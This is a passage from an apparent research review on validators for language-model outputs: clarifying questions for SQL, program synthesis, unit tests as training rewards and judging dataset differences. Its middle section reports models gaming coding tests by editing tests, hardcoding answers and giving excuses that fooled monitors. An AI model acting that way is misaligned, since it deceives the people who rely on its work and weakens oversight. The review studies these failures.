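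AskWise avoids this by running the candidate queries before asking. Suppose three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order has no recorded amount. A request for total revenue returns $100 whether or not pending orders count. If the missing amount turns out to be $50, counting pending orders gives $150, while excluding them still gives $100. Liang and colleagues treat how to read the request and how to correct the data as separate choices. Their system asks about a choice only after finding two cases that differ in that choice alone and return different answers. It stops once all remaining possibilities give the same answer, even if some choices are still open.

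In simulated sales tasks with four such choices, asking about all of them produced correct answers, but 79% of the questions made no difference. Asking only about the choices that mattered was just as accurate and needed fewer than one question per task on average. The guarantee assumes that users answer truthfully and that the right combination is among the possibilities.

Other systems give users more control over the conversation. *AmbiSQL* (2025) looks for ambiguities over several rounds and rewrites the request before another model produces SQL. *ARCS* (2026) offers multiple-choice questions, and sliders for vague amounts such as a "high" transaction value. Users can also reject a proposed ambiguity, for instance because the system has misunderstood the request. APEL's students could only mention such problems in a comment.

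### Describing behaviour instead of showing an example

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that single examples are often tiring to judge and cover too little. The paper's system, Socrates, describes a whole class of inputs and has the user choose how the program should behave on them. For example, if a table contains several rows for the same user, the program could return one row per user, one per user and date, or every original row.

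Socrates first looks for a simple condition under which many pairs of candidate programs behave differently. It then sorts the candidates into a few groups according to what they do under that condition. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the condition and the groups into a question with answer options. The system prefers questions with a high value of

1 − (size of the largest group / number of candidates)

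This is the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would eliminate, so it measures the worst case, whereas APEL uses the average. Socrates also subtracts a penalty for complicated wording, which serves roughly the same purpose as APEL's limit on records.

The researchers tested Socrates on 157 tasks that involved tables, structured data files and images. With a simulated user who always answered correctly, it found the intended program every time. Two earlier methods that ask users to label inputs succeeded on 77.5% and 76.2% of the table and data-file tasks, and a third succeeded on 85.5% of the image tasks. Most of the failures occurred because the earlier methods drew their questions from a fixed set of inputs and stopped when the remaining programs agreed on all of them, even though some of those programs behaved differently on other inputs.

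The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers always included the intended program among the candidates and the simulated user answered every question correctly. In a study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of Socrates' questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to label inputs, and took about the same time either way. A wrong answer permanently eliminates the right program in Socrates but only lowers its probability in APEL. At 88.5% accuracy, with four questions per task and independent mistakes, Socrates would keep the right program only about 61% of the time (0.885⁴).

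The student study also changed two things at once. Labelling an input often meant producing the answer, such as typing out a table or finding the right faces in a photograph, while Socrates let people choose from a short list. Barnaby and colleagues did not test APEL's combination of a concrete example and a list of outputs. Their results therefore show that choosing is easier than producing an answer, but not whether a description is easier to judge than a small table. Their participants could also program, unlike APEL's.

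Socrates works with descriptions partly because inputs such as photographs are hard to generate on demand. Programs that process photographs raise another difficulty, because the neural networks they use can make mistakes. In APEL, only the person can be wrong about the output, because a computer runs each SQL query exactly as written. But a program that crops pictures of people holding baseball bats depends on a neural network to find the bats. If the network misses one, the right program produces the wrong picture, and the user's correct answer rules out that program. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a system called SmartLabel.

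SmartLabel replaces the network's single guess with a set of guesses that very probably includes the correct one. If a handwritten digit might be 0 or 8, a program that counts digits above 5 might return either of two totals, and the system keeps the program as long as the user's answer matches one of them. This rules out fewer programs, so the user has to answer more questions, some about the program's output and some about what an image shows. SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, with an average of 4.9 rounds of questions, compared with at most 65% for earlier methods.

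SmartLabel is also the third older method in the comparison with Socrates, where it scored 85.5%. That later test took image tasks from SmartLabel's test but left out a group of tasks on visual arithmetic. It was also demanding, because a program had to behave correctly on every possible input.

### A proposer that stayed fixed

Zhong and colleagues intended their labels for training, but they did not retrain Codex or any other model on them. Codex therefore could not learn which faults the students overlooked or which ones small tables could not reveal, so the study provides no direct evidence about a proposer that adapts to the people checking it.

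APEL may hold up better than the evaluators' tests in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Those evaluators chose inputs that were easy to work out, and the trained programs tended to succeed on those inputs. APEL chooses inputs on which the candidates disagree, including awkward cases that a person might not think of. But its search can find such inputs only if the proposer supplies candidates that disagree. If every candidate matched students by first name, all of them would return "Alice" for the two-row table, and the search would have no basis for selecting it. Training that gave all the candidates the same fault would therefore weaken the check, even if the people answering the questions were as careful as before.

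## Test cases as a training signal

APEL used return values to choose among programs written by a model, but it did not train the model. Developers now train models with *unit tests*, which compare a program's return values with the expected ones. Once the tests exist, a computer can run them on millions of programs without human input, which makes it practical to score every attempt in a long training run.

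### How a test result becomes a reward

The model writes several programs for the same problem. A computer runs the tests on each program and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't. Common training methods such as GRPO then make the model more likely to write programs like those that scored above the average for that problem and less likely to write programs like the rest.

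Suppose that three of eight attempts are correct programs, one is a wrong program that still passes the tests, and four fail. If passing gives a reward of 1 and failing gives 0, the average reward is 0.5. All four passing programs are 0.5 above that average, so training reinforces the wrong program as strongly as the correct ones.

If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A common remedy is to reward the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that this gives the model feedback more often but does not reliably make it better at writing correct programs. The share of tests passed is a poor measure of progress. On a yes-or-no problem, for example, a program that always answers "yes" may pass half the tests without containing any part of the solution. Partly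 successful programs in the same group can also push the model in conflicting directions that cancel out.

Wrong programs can pass any finite set of tests. For example, if a function gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 1,024 possible inputs, twenty tests fix 20 of the answers and leave the other 1,004 open, so 2¹⁰⁰⁴ different functions pass and only one of them is right. A model would never write most of these functions. In practice, as in the analysis by Moya and colleagues, the important quantity is how often the model writes a wrong function that passes.

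### Tests too thin to expose faults

HumanEval, a once-standard collection of 164 short programming problems, averaged 9.6 tests per problem. One problem is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the common elements and then converted them to a set, a data structure that does not preserve order. The program still passed all of HumanEval's tests for the problem because the results happened to come out in order.

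In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average to 764 tests per problem and rescored 26 models. The largest drop in success rates ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Two models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the larger set.

Thin tests are also a problem on larger tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets a report of something to fix and the project's code before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a change to that code. The patch passes if tests that used to fail now succeed and tests that used to succeed still do. Most of these tests come from the project's own developers, who wrote them to confirm one fix, not to tell right patches from wrong ones in general.

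In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

The researchers built the new tests in stages. A language model first wrote tests from the problem and the original fix, and these exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests for relevant lines of code that no test had yet run raised the number only to 198. The researchers then had a model write *mutants*, versions of the original fix that contained a subtle error but still passed the existing tests, and wrote further tests to catch them, which raised the number to 251. A test that runs a faulty line exposes the fault only if it also checks something that the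 fault changes.

An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), examined SWE-bench problems where its new tests had shown the old ones to be insufficient. On those problems, it found that 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong in SWE-bench Verified, and 170 of 599 (28.4%) in the smaller SWE-bench Lite. Because the rates cover only those problems, they are poor estimates for the benchmarks as a whole.

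Insufficient test coverage is also a common cause of faulty programs earning rewards in training, after which the model gets worse, according to *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026). *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that tests better at detecting subtle bugs can greatly improve a model's programming after reinforcement learning.

### Tests that reject correct programs

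Adding tests can create the opposite problem. One SWE-bench problem is to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The original fix also converted other values, such as numbers, into text, but the original test used only a password stored as text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the function named in the request accepts only text. That is reasonable, but the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention the conversion, so someone else could call their new test unfair.

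When they inspected the results by hand, they found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 problems unfairly required details specific to the original fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the figures above.

The tests that came with SWE-bench Verified have the same fault, even though experts had selected its 500 problems from 1,699 partly to avoid it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, or 27.6%. These were the ones that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

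- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests, for example, used a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. A correct patch that gave the function another name, or did without it, would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three.
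- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. Unfair tests are probably less common among the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit, because o3 solved those consistently. Thin tests could be just as common there, or more common.

Unfair tests also favour models that were trained on the original fix. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the fix or details of the description for some problems, which means those problems were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting's name from Django's release notes.

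OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. An automated filter checked all of them and flagged 286 as possibly broken, and reviewers then examined only those 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all the public problems), and software engineers in a separate review judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The true figure could be higher if the filter missed some broken problems.

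The best model's pass rate on those 731 problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken problems have tests that are too easy to pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems, while the agents put the figure at 4.1% in their review. The benchmark can therefore understate a model's ability on some problems and overstate it on others, and these errors may not cancel out.

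In training too, reducing one kind of error can increase the other. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) adds tests to training problems and measures the effect on programs already known to be right or wrong. On one problem, the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct programs that passed also fell, from 100% to 80.52%. If the model wrote equal numbers of right and wrong programs, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong would fall from about 17% to under 4%, which seems worth the loss of some correct programs. But on another problem, the new inputs took so long to process that most correct programs ran out of time. The paper therefore limits how many known correct programs a new set of tests may reject.

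The rule for combining test results affects which programs are accepted. If a program must pass every test, a single mistaken test rejects all the correct programs. A majority vote can still accept correct programs when a few tests are mistaken, but it also accepts a program that fails only on rare inputs. Voting works best when the tests differ. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), tests written by a small model were individually worse than those written by a much larger one. But a vote over 100 of the small model's tests did better than a vote over 100 of the larger model's, perhaps because the small model's tests were more varied.

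### Models that pass the tests without doing the task

A wrong program that passes its tests may be an honest mistake, but models also sometimes cheat, for instance by changing the tests or writing special cases for the test inputs. To measure this, Ziqian Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered existing programming problems so that the tests contradicted the description. They told models to follow the description and, if the tests were wrong, to stop and explain why. No program could follow the description and still pass, so every pass counted as cheating.

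GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench problems in which one expected result was wrong. It passed 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other, though a contradiction is harder to mistake for a real requirement. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter problems, it passed only 2.9% of those with one wrong expected result.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. With looser instructions, GPT-5 passed 92% of the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, but with the strictest ones it passed 1%. On the corresponding SWE-bench problems, the strictest instructions lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving GPT-5 a formal way to stop and ask for human help lowered it further, to 9%, but this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

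The experiment shows what models do when honest work cannot succeed. It doesn't show how often they would cheat on a problem they could solve. The models also date from 2025, but the behaviour has not gone away. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts:

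| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Each estimate also depends on METR having found the cheating.

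None of these results shows that training on tests caused the behaviour, but smaller experiments suggest that it can. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models, then gave them programming problems of a different kind, each with up to three visible tests and a larger number of hidden ones. Among programs that passed the visible tests, it measured the share that did so by copying the expected answers or returning fixed values. That share rose after training in every model and reached 41% in one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites another benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of such behaviour from 0.6% to 13.9%.

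### Known tests and fresh ones

The simplest way to pass without solving the problem is to store the answers. Suppose the task is to add up the digits of any whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, and the visible tests use 500 different numbers below 1,000. Consider three faulty programs:

- Program A stores the 500 expected answers in a table and returns 0 for every other number.
- Program B adds only the last three digits.
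- Program C is right except when the number is exactly 1,000,000.

All three pass every visible test. The accompanying table shows how likely each is to fail one new test with a randomly chosen number.

| Program | New number below 1,000 | New number from the full range |
|---|---|---|
| A: stored answers | 50% | 99.95% |
| B: last three digits | 0% | 99.9% |
| C: wrong at 1,000,000 | 0% | 0.0001% |

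Adding more visible tests doesn't expose Program A, because its table can be extended to cover them. Even if the tests covered every number from 1 to 999, it could pass them all and still fail on almost any number from the full range. New tests easily expose Program A, but they don't expose Program B if their author also prefers small numbers. New tests that use random numbers will almost never expose Program C.

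Zhao and colleagues found a real case like Program A. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked the same features in combination. One agent had to write a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run. It wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a fake that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the fake because it selected whichever version scored best on the visible tests. The optimisation pressure came from selection alone, since nobody trained the agent on these tests.

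Such deliberate cases were rare. In a more typical case, a database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its features worked separately but failed together because they did not share the necessary information. Zhao and colleagues call any gap between the two scores "reward hacking". That label is too broad, because a program's author may have been unable to do better, and *Countdown-Code* warns that failing hidden tests is not evidence of gaming on its own. But for the person relying on the tests, the database is equally broken whether or not its author gamed them.

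Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones reduced the gap for the database from 35 percentage points to 9 but increased the gap for the compiler by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no incentive to do it.

### Hiding the tests or writing them afterwards

Hiding the tests prevents a model from copying answers from them. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding them reduced cheating to nearly zero, but models also solved fewer of the unaltered problems because they had lost a useful source of information. Hidden tests can also leak. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about them during its evaluation.

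Hiding tests from a model does not make them more thorough. Models do not see SWE-bench Verified's tests, yet about a fifth of the patches that passed them failed the stronger tests by Yu and colleagues. In training, hidden tests can also shape a model that never reads them, because over many attempts it is rewarded for the programs that pass. If all the hidden tests use small numbers, a program like B will keep earning full reward.

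A validator can instead generate new inputs after the program is finished, as Liu and colleagues did on a large scale. ChatGPT wrote some difficult inputs for each problem, and a simple program made thousands of variations by changing numbers or by removing, repeating and replacing items in lists. The researchers also wrote rules for which inputs were valid, so that programs would not fail on inputs they were never meant to accept.

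They ran a trusted solution to find the right output for each new input. Needing a trusted solution is the main limitation of the method, because a developer who already had one would not need the model's program. Yu and colleagues also depend on one. Even a trusted solution can be wrong, and Liu and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's own solutions. Without a trusted solution, a language model can predict the outputs, but its mistakes then become mistakes in the reward. A developer can also ask a person, as APEL does.

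New inputs also stop being new if developers keep training on them. Generating a fresh batch each time prevents a model from passing with a stored table of answers, but the batches may resemble one another. A model could then learn to handle the inputs the generator usually produces and still be wrong on others. Searching for inputs that expose plausible errors, as Yu and colleagues did with mutants, reduces this risk to the extent that a person or program can anticipate the errors.

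### Checking properties instead of single answers

*Property-based testing* doesn't require knowing the correct output for each input. The tester states a property that every output must have, then has a computer generate many inputs and look for one whose output lacks it. ChatGPT's faulty program for finding the common elements of two lists was supposed to return them sorted. Checking that each result was sorted could have exposed the error on a suitable input, without a trusted solution to compare against.

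One useful property of digit sums is that a number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by 9. For example, 4,752 has a digit sum of 18, and both are divisible by 9. Program A returns 0 for a number it hasn't stored, which satisfies the property only if the number is divisible by 9. A random number from the full range therefore exposes it about eight times in nine. The same is true of Program B. This check works on numbers of any size, and nobody has to add up their digits.

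Wrong programs can have the property too. A program that returns its input unchanged passes every time. Adding a second property, that the answer can't exceed 54 (the digit sum of 999,999), rules that program out. But a program that returns the remainder after division by 9 has both properties and is wrong for most numbers. It is also simple, so a model rewarded only for these properties might well find it. To be safe, the properties together have to rule out every wrong answer, and writing such a list can be as hard as writing the program. Random inputs are still unlikely to include the one number on which Program C fails.

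Both Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues compared programs with known solutions, so their results don't show how reliable property checks would be for a model trained to pass them. It makes sense to combine property checks with ordinary tests because they miss different errors. For instance, the program that returns the remainder gives 1 for 19, so an ordinary test that expects 10 would catch the error.

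### Locking the tests and reading the code

A simpler option is to make the tests read-only, so the model can see and run them but cannot change them. In *ImpossibleBench*, this preserved performance on the original problems better than hiding the tests. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but OpenAI's models cheated in more ways. Read-only tests also don't prevent a model from using a stored table of answers or writing a program that is wrong on untested inputs.

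A second validator can read the code for signs that it was written just to pass the tests, such as special treatment of one input, which more tests could miss. It can also distinguish a stored table of answers from an ordinary bug when both fail the hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) tried hidden tests, language model judges and automatic detection of edited test files, alongside human review. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, the judges detected gaming better than the hidden tests did.

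How well this works depends on the task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in records of GPT-5 and other models at work. The Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short LiveCodeBench problems. On the larger SWE-bench problems, the weaker model caught 42% to 50% and the stronger 57% to 65%. The monitors sometimes missed cheating because the model gave a plausible excuse. In one case, a model broke the instructions to satisfy a test and explained that it was keeping the software compatible with older versions. The monitor accepted the explanation, much as the readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted well-argued wrong answers.

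Nobody had trained those models to get past the monitors, so the detection rates may not hold for a model that has learned to write more convincing excuses or more tangled code. METR raises a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. It is somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was fairly obvious, and it approves of OpenAI's choice not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR says it might become more concerned if a later model appeared to cheat much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

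## Describing a dataset by judging one sample at a time

Just as a test case checks a program on one input, a validator can check a claim about a large collection of text by judging one text at a time. Suppose doctors have thousands of patient reports on each of two drugs and suspect that patients on drug A mention paranoia more often. A validator can judge whether each report in a sample mentions paranoia, and the doctors can then compare the share of reports that do for each drug.

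The general task is to state in plain language how two collections differ when both are too large for anyone to read. Possible differences have to be proposed before they can be checked, and these methods use a language model to propose them.

### Proposing from a few texts and checking on many

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used GPT-3 as the proposer. GPT-3 could take in only a few texts at a time, so each prompt contained five from each collection. To make these examples informative, they trained a classifier to guess which collection a text came from and drew many of the examples from the texts it classified most confidently. GPT-3 then described how the second group differed from the first. Repeating this with different texts produced 60 candidate descriptions.

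A description based on ten texts may fit only by chance, so a second model, the validator, took one text from each collection and judged whether the description fitted one better than the other. It did this for 400 random pairs, and the user received the five descriptions that best distinguished the collections.

The researchers tested the method on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. They compared the descriptions by hand, without knowing which version of the system had written each one, and counted a success if any of the system's five descriptions meant the same or nearly the same as a human description.

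| Proposer | Validator | Successes out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, not trained for the task | no | 4 (7%) |
| Smaller GPT-3, not trained for the task | yes | 17 (31%) |
| Smaller GPT-3, trained for the task | yes | 33 (61%) |
| Larger GPT-3, trained for the task | yes | 41 (76%) |

Adding the validator more than quadrupled the success rate of the untrained proposer. The researchers did not systematically test whether it still helped after the proposer had been trained, though they saw it remove some irrelevant descriptions.

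Some of the system's descriptions were better than the human ones. Several research teams had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models could tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" sentences as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" ones as quotes from film reviews. The paper that introduced SUBJ confirms that the sentences came from these sources.

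The system reported that spam in one collection of messages contained more hyperlinks than non-spam. The researchers then gave ten of their own work messages, all containing links, to a classifier trained on that collection. It labelled all ten as spam, but when the researchers removed the links, it no longer labelled any of them as spam.

### The validity score

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system called D5. Unlike in the 2022 system, the user states a goal, such as comparing side effects, and the validator judges one text at a time instead of a pair.

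For a hypothesis h and a text x, let T(h, x) be the certainty that h is true of x, from 0 to 1. The *validity* of h is the average certainty in collection A minus the average in collection B:

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over A − average of T(h, x) over B

If every verdict is yes or no, V is the share of samples in A for which the hypothesis is true minus the share in B. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two shares are equal.

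D5 splits each collection in half. The proposer is given texts from the first half and writes 60 hypotheses about how A differs from B. A language model, Flan-T5, then judges them on texts from the same half, which gives V′, an estimate of V. D5 keeps a hypothesis if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times, then repeats the process for how B differs from A. Three crowdworkers judge each text in the second half, and their average answer gives T. Using new texts prevents a hypothesis from scoring well just because it suits the texts it was based on.

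The researchers built 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each problem, the two collections differed in two ways, only one of which was relevant to the goal. For example, A might be English text about sport and B French text about art, with the goal of comparing topics. The table shows how often D5's best hypothesis had the same meaning as the right answer.

| Proposer | No goal or validator | Goal only | Validator only | Both |
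|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 8% | 15% | 27% |

These rates are low partly because the scoring was strict and each collection had only ten texts. If similar answers also count, GPT-4 with both aids reaches 53%. Without the validator, D5 picked a hypothesis from the list at random, so the validator's contribution is its improvement over a random choice.

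### Differences that arise by chance

Suppose that a validator reads 100 reviews from each of two shops and finds complaints about delivery in 62 of the first and 41 of the second. V is 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21. Its standard error, which measures how much V would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.069

The difference is about 3.0 standard errors from zero. If the shops did not really differ, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur slightly more than once in 1,000 tries. That is strong evidence for a single hypothesis chosen in advance.

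The difference between the shops is weaker evidence if this hypothesis was the best of 60. At the usual 5% threshold, 60 false hypotheses would produce three false positives on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 95% if the tests were independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, which requires a z of at least 3.14, so the difference just misses. With 400 reviews from each shop and the same percentages, z would double to about 6.1 and the difference would pass easily.

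Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false discovery, which can be too strict when a researcher mainly wants a list of good leads. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false discoveries in the list. It ranks the results by p-value (the probability of such a result by chance), smallest first. With m tests and a limit of 10%, it finds the last rank k whose p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m, then keeps every result up to that rank.

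Zhong and colleagues used this procedure for their human checks. D5 had produced 3,296 discoveries on 675 real problems, and checking them all would have cost too much. They picked 21 that were relevant, easy for crowdworkers to judge and likely to pass, spent about $1,500 on judgments and kept 13. Correcting for 21 tests instead of thousands is legitimate because the crowdworkers judged new texts. But the weakest of the 13, about disasters and crimes in news headlines, probably should not have passed, because its p-value is 0.070 and the standard cut-off at that rank would be 0.062. Because the 21 were hand-picked, their success rate is also weak evidence about the other 3,275.

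Chance is probably not the main problem with the others. If D5 tested 60 hypotheses in each direction on every problem, it tested about 81,000. Even if all of them were false, about 81 would pass a threshold of one in 1,000, which is a small fraction of 3,296. A validator that makes the same mistake on thousands of texts is a bigger problem, because a significance test treats its judgments as correct.

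### A validator that makes mistakes

Let t be the true share of texts that fit a hypothesis. The validator wrongly says yes to a share a of the texts that do not fit (its false-positive rate) and wrongly says no to a share b of those that do (its false-negative rate). The share it reports is

m = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a = a + (1 − a − b)t

If a and b are the same in both collections, the first term cancels when we subtract one share from the other:

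measured V = (1 − a − b) × true V

As long as a + b is less than 1, errors of this kind can only shrink the difference. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a true V of 0.30 is measured as 0.21. The validator can make up for this by reading about twice as many texts. If a + b equals 1, its verdicts carry no information, and if a + b is above 1, the measured difference has the wrong sign.

The result changes when the error rates differ between the collections. If the true share is t in both, so that the true V is 0, then

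measured V = (a_A − a_B)(1 − t) − (b_A − b_B)t

D5's instructions to crowdworkers warn against an error that could create a false difference between two collections. A review that says "Really love the flight!!" does not praise the breakfast, but a careless reader may assume the passenger liked that too. Suppose that 10% of the reviews in each collection praise the breakfast, and that the validator catches all of them. Most reviews in collection A are glowing, and the validator wrongly marks 20% of those that do not praise the breakfast as praising it. Reviews in collection B are less enthusiastic, and the validator makes this mistake on only 2% of them. The measured rates are then 28% for A and about 12% for B, a false difference of about 16 percentage points.

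Using more samples makes the false difference caused by the validator's mistake more statistically significant. With 100 reviews from each collection, z is about 2.9, which would fail the Bonferroni test for 60 hypotheses, but with 400 from each it is about 5.9, which passes.

To correct for this, a researcher needs the validator's error rates for each collection separately. People can estimate them by labeling some texts from each collection and comparing their answers with the validator's. The true share is then (m − a)/(1 − a − b), which gives 10% for both collections in this example. An overall accuracy figure is not enough because it doesn't show how the errors are distributed.

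The wording of a hypothesis can also create a false difference even when every verdict is correct. When comparing reviews of American Airlines and Delta, D5 generated the hypothesis "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Reviews of Delta rarely mention American's staff, so V would be positive even if both airlines' staff were equally rude. The hypothesis should leave out the airline's name.

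### How well the model agreed with people

D5's 13 published discoveries allow a comparison between the model's score, V′, and the crowdworkers' score, V. The accompanying table shows five of them.

| Collection A, compared with B | More often in A | V (people) | V′ (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines from 2020, compared with 2019 | discusses the coronavirus | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary, compared with the main airline | mentions a lack of legroom | 0.16 | 0.38 |
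| Obama's speeches on immigrants, compared with Trump's | argues for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| A cluster of similar poems, compared with other poems | conveys a feeling through vivid imagery | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Happy moments described by women, compared with men | mentions children or family | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The two scores ranked the discoveries similarly, with a correlation of 0.71. But V′ was higher than V for all 13, and on average it was about two and a half times as large. If the model's errors only shrank differences, we would expect its scores to be too low.

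One explanation is that V is too low as well. Crowdworkers could answer "likely yes" or "likely no", which counted as 0.75 and 0.25. If they always hedged like this, V would be half its true size. Another explanation is that the model's error rates differed between collections. D5 would make this worse by keeping the hypotheses with convincing differences in V′, which will tend to include the ones its validator overrates. The published scores do not show how much each explanation contributes.

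Crowdworkers can also be biased. Zhong and colleagues point out that crowdworkers who associate women's activities with family may see family in more of the women's texts, creating a difference that isn't in the texts. Adding more crowdworkers with the same association would not correct the error.

One safeguard is to check a discovery with a tool that is likely to make different mistakes. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, did this for discoveries made with VisDiff, a version of the method for images. VisDiff's output suggested that two image classifiers made more mistakes on pictures that included people. The researchers used a separate object detector to find such pictures, and the classifiers' accuracy was about three percentage points lower on them. VisDiff's output also described a newer image generator's colours as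 more vibrant than its predecessor's. The researchers measured colour saturation directly and found that it was higher by only 2% on one set of prompts and 5% on another.

### What single-sample checks cannot settle

A difference can have a high validity score and still be irrelevant to the user's goal. If a teacher wants to know how the writing style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" has a validity of 1 but is useless. D5 encourages relevant hypotheses by including the goal in the proposer's prompt. In a blind comparison on real problems, the researchers rated 79% of hypotheses as fully relevant when GPT-3's prompt included the goal, and 52% when it did not.

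Relevance is also hard to delegate to crowdworkers or GPT-4. Crowdworkers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the researchers' own, and GPT-4's had 0.45. Novelty was harder still, and the researchers agreed with each other less about it than about relevance. They counted a discovery as new if it would be difficult to think of without seeing the texts. This can't be judged from a single text, because it depends on what people already know.

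Some judgments about single texts need an expert. It takes medical training to judge reliably whether a report of drug use involves psychedelics, and legal training to judge whether a contract grants an irrevocable licence. Splitting a claim about the dataset into claims about single texts does not help a non-expert make these judgments.

Validity does not establish a cause either. The women's accounts of happy moments mention family more often, but perhaps they mention people of all kinds more often. A difference can also come from a third factor. Suppose that for both airlines, 40% of reviews of long flights and 10% of reviews of short flights complain about legroom. If 70% of airline A's reviews and 30% of airline B's are of long flights, the overall rates are 31% and 19%. V is therefore 0.12, even though the two airlines' passengers complain equally often on flights of similar length.

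*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by letting researchers name such factors in advance and accounting for them when searching for differences. This can also reveal a difference that runs in opposite directions in two subgroups and cancels out overall. The method does not help with a factor that nobody named or recorded.

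Other properties belong only to a collection as a whole. If half of a shop's five-star reviews are near-copies of one another, each may still look ordinary on its own. Someone judging one text at a time also can't tell how varied the texts are, or whether one event prompted many of them. GPT-3 often wrote hypotheses such as "is more likely to include slang", which cannot be true or false of one text. D5 had to rewrite them as "includes slang", but a similar rewrite would not work for near-copies.

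### Richer models of a dataset

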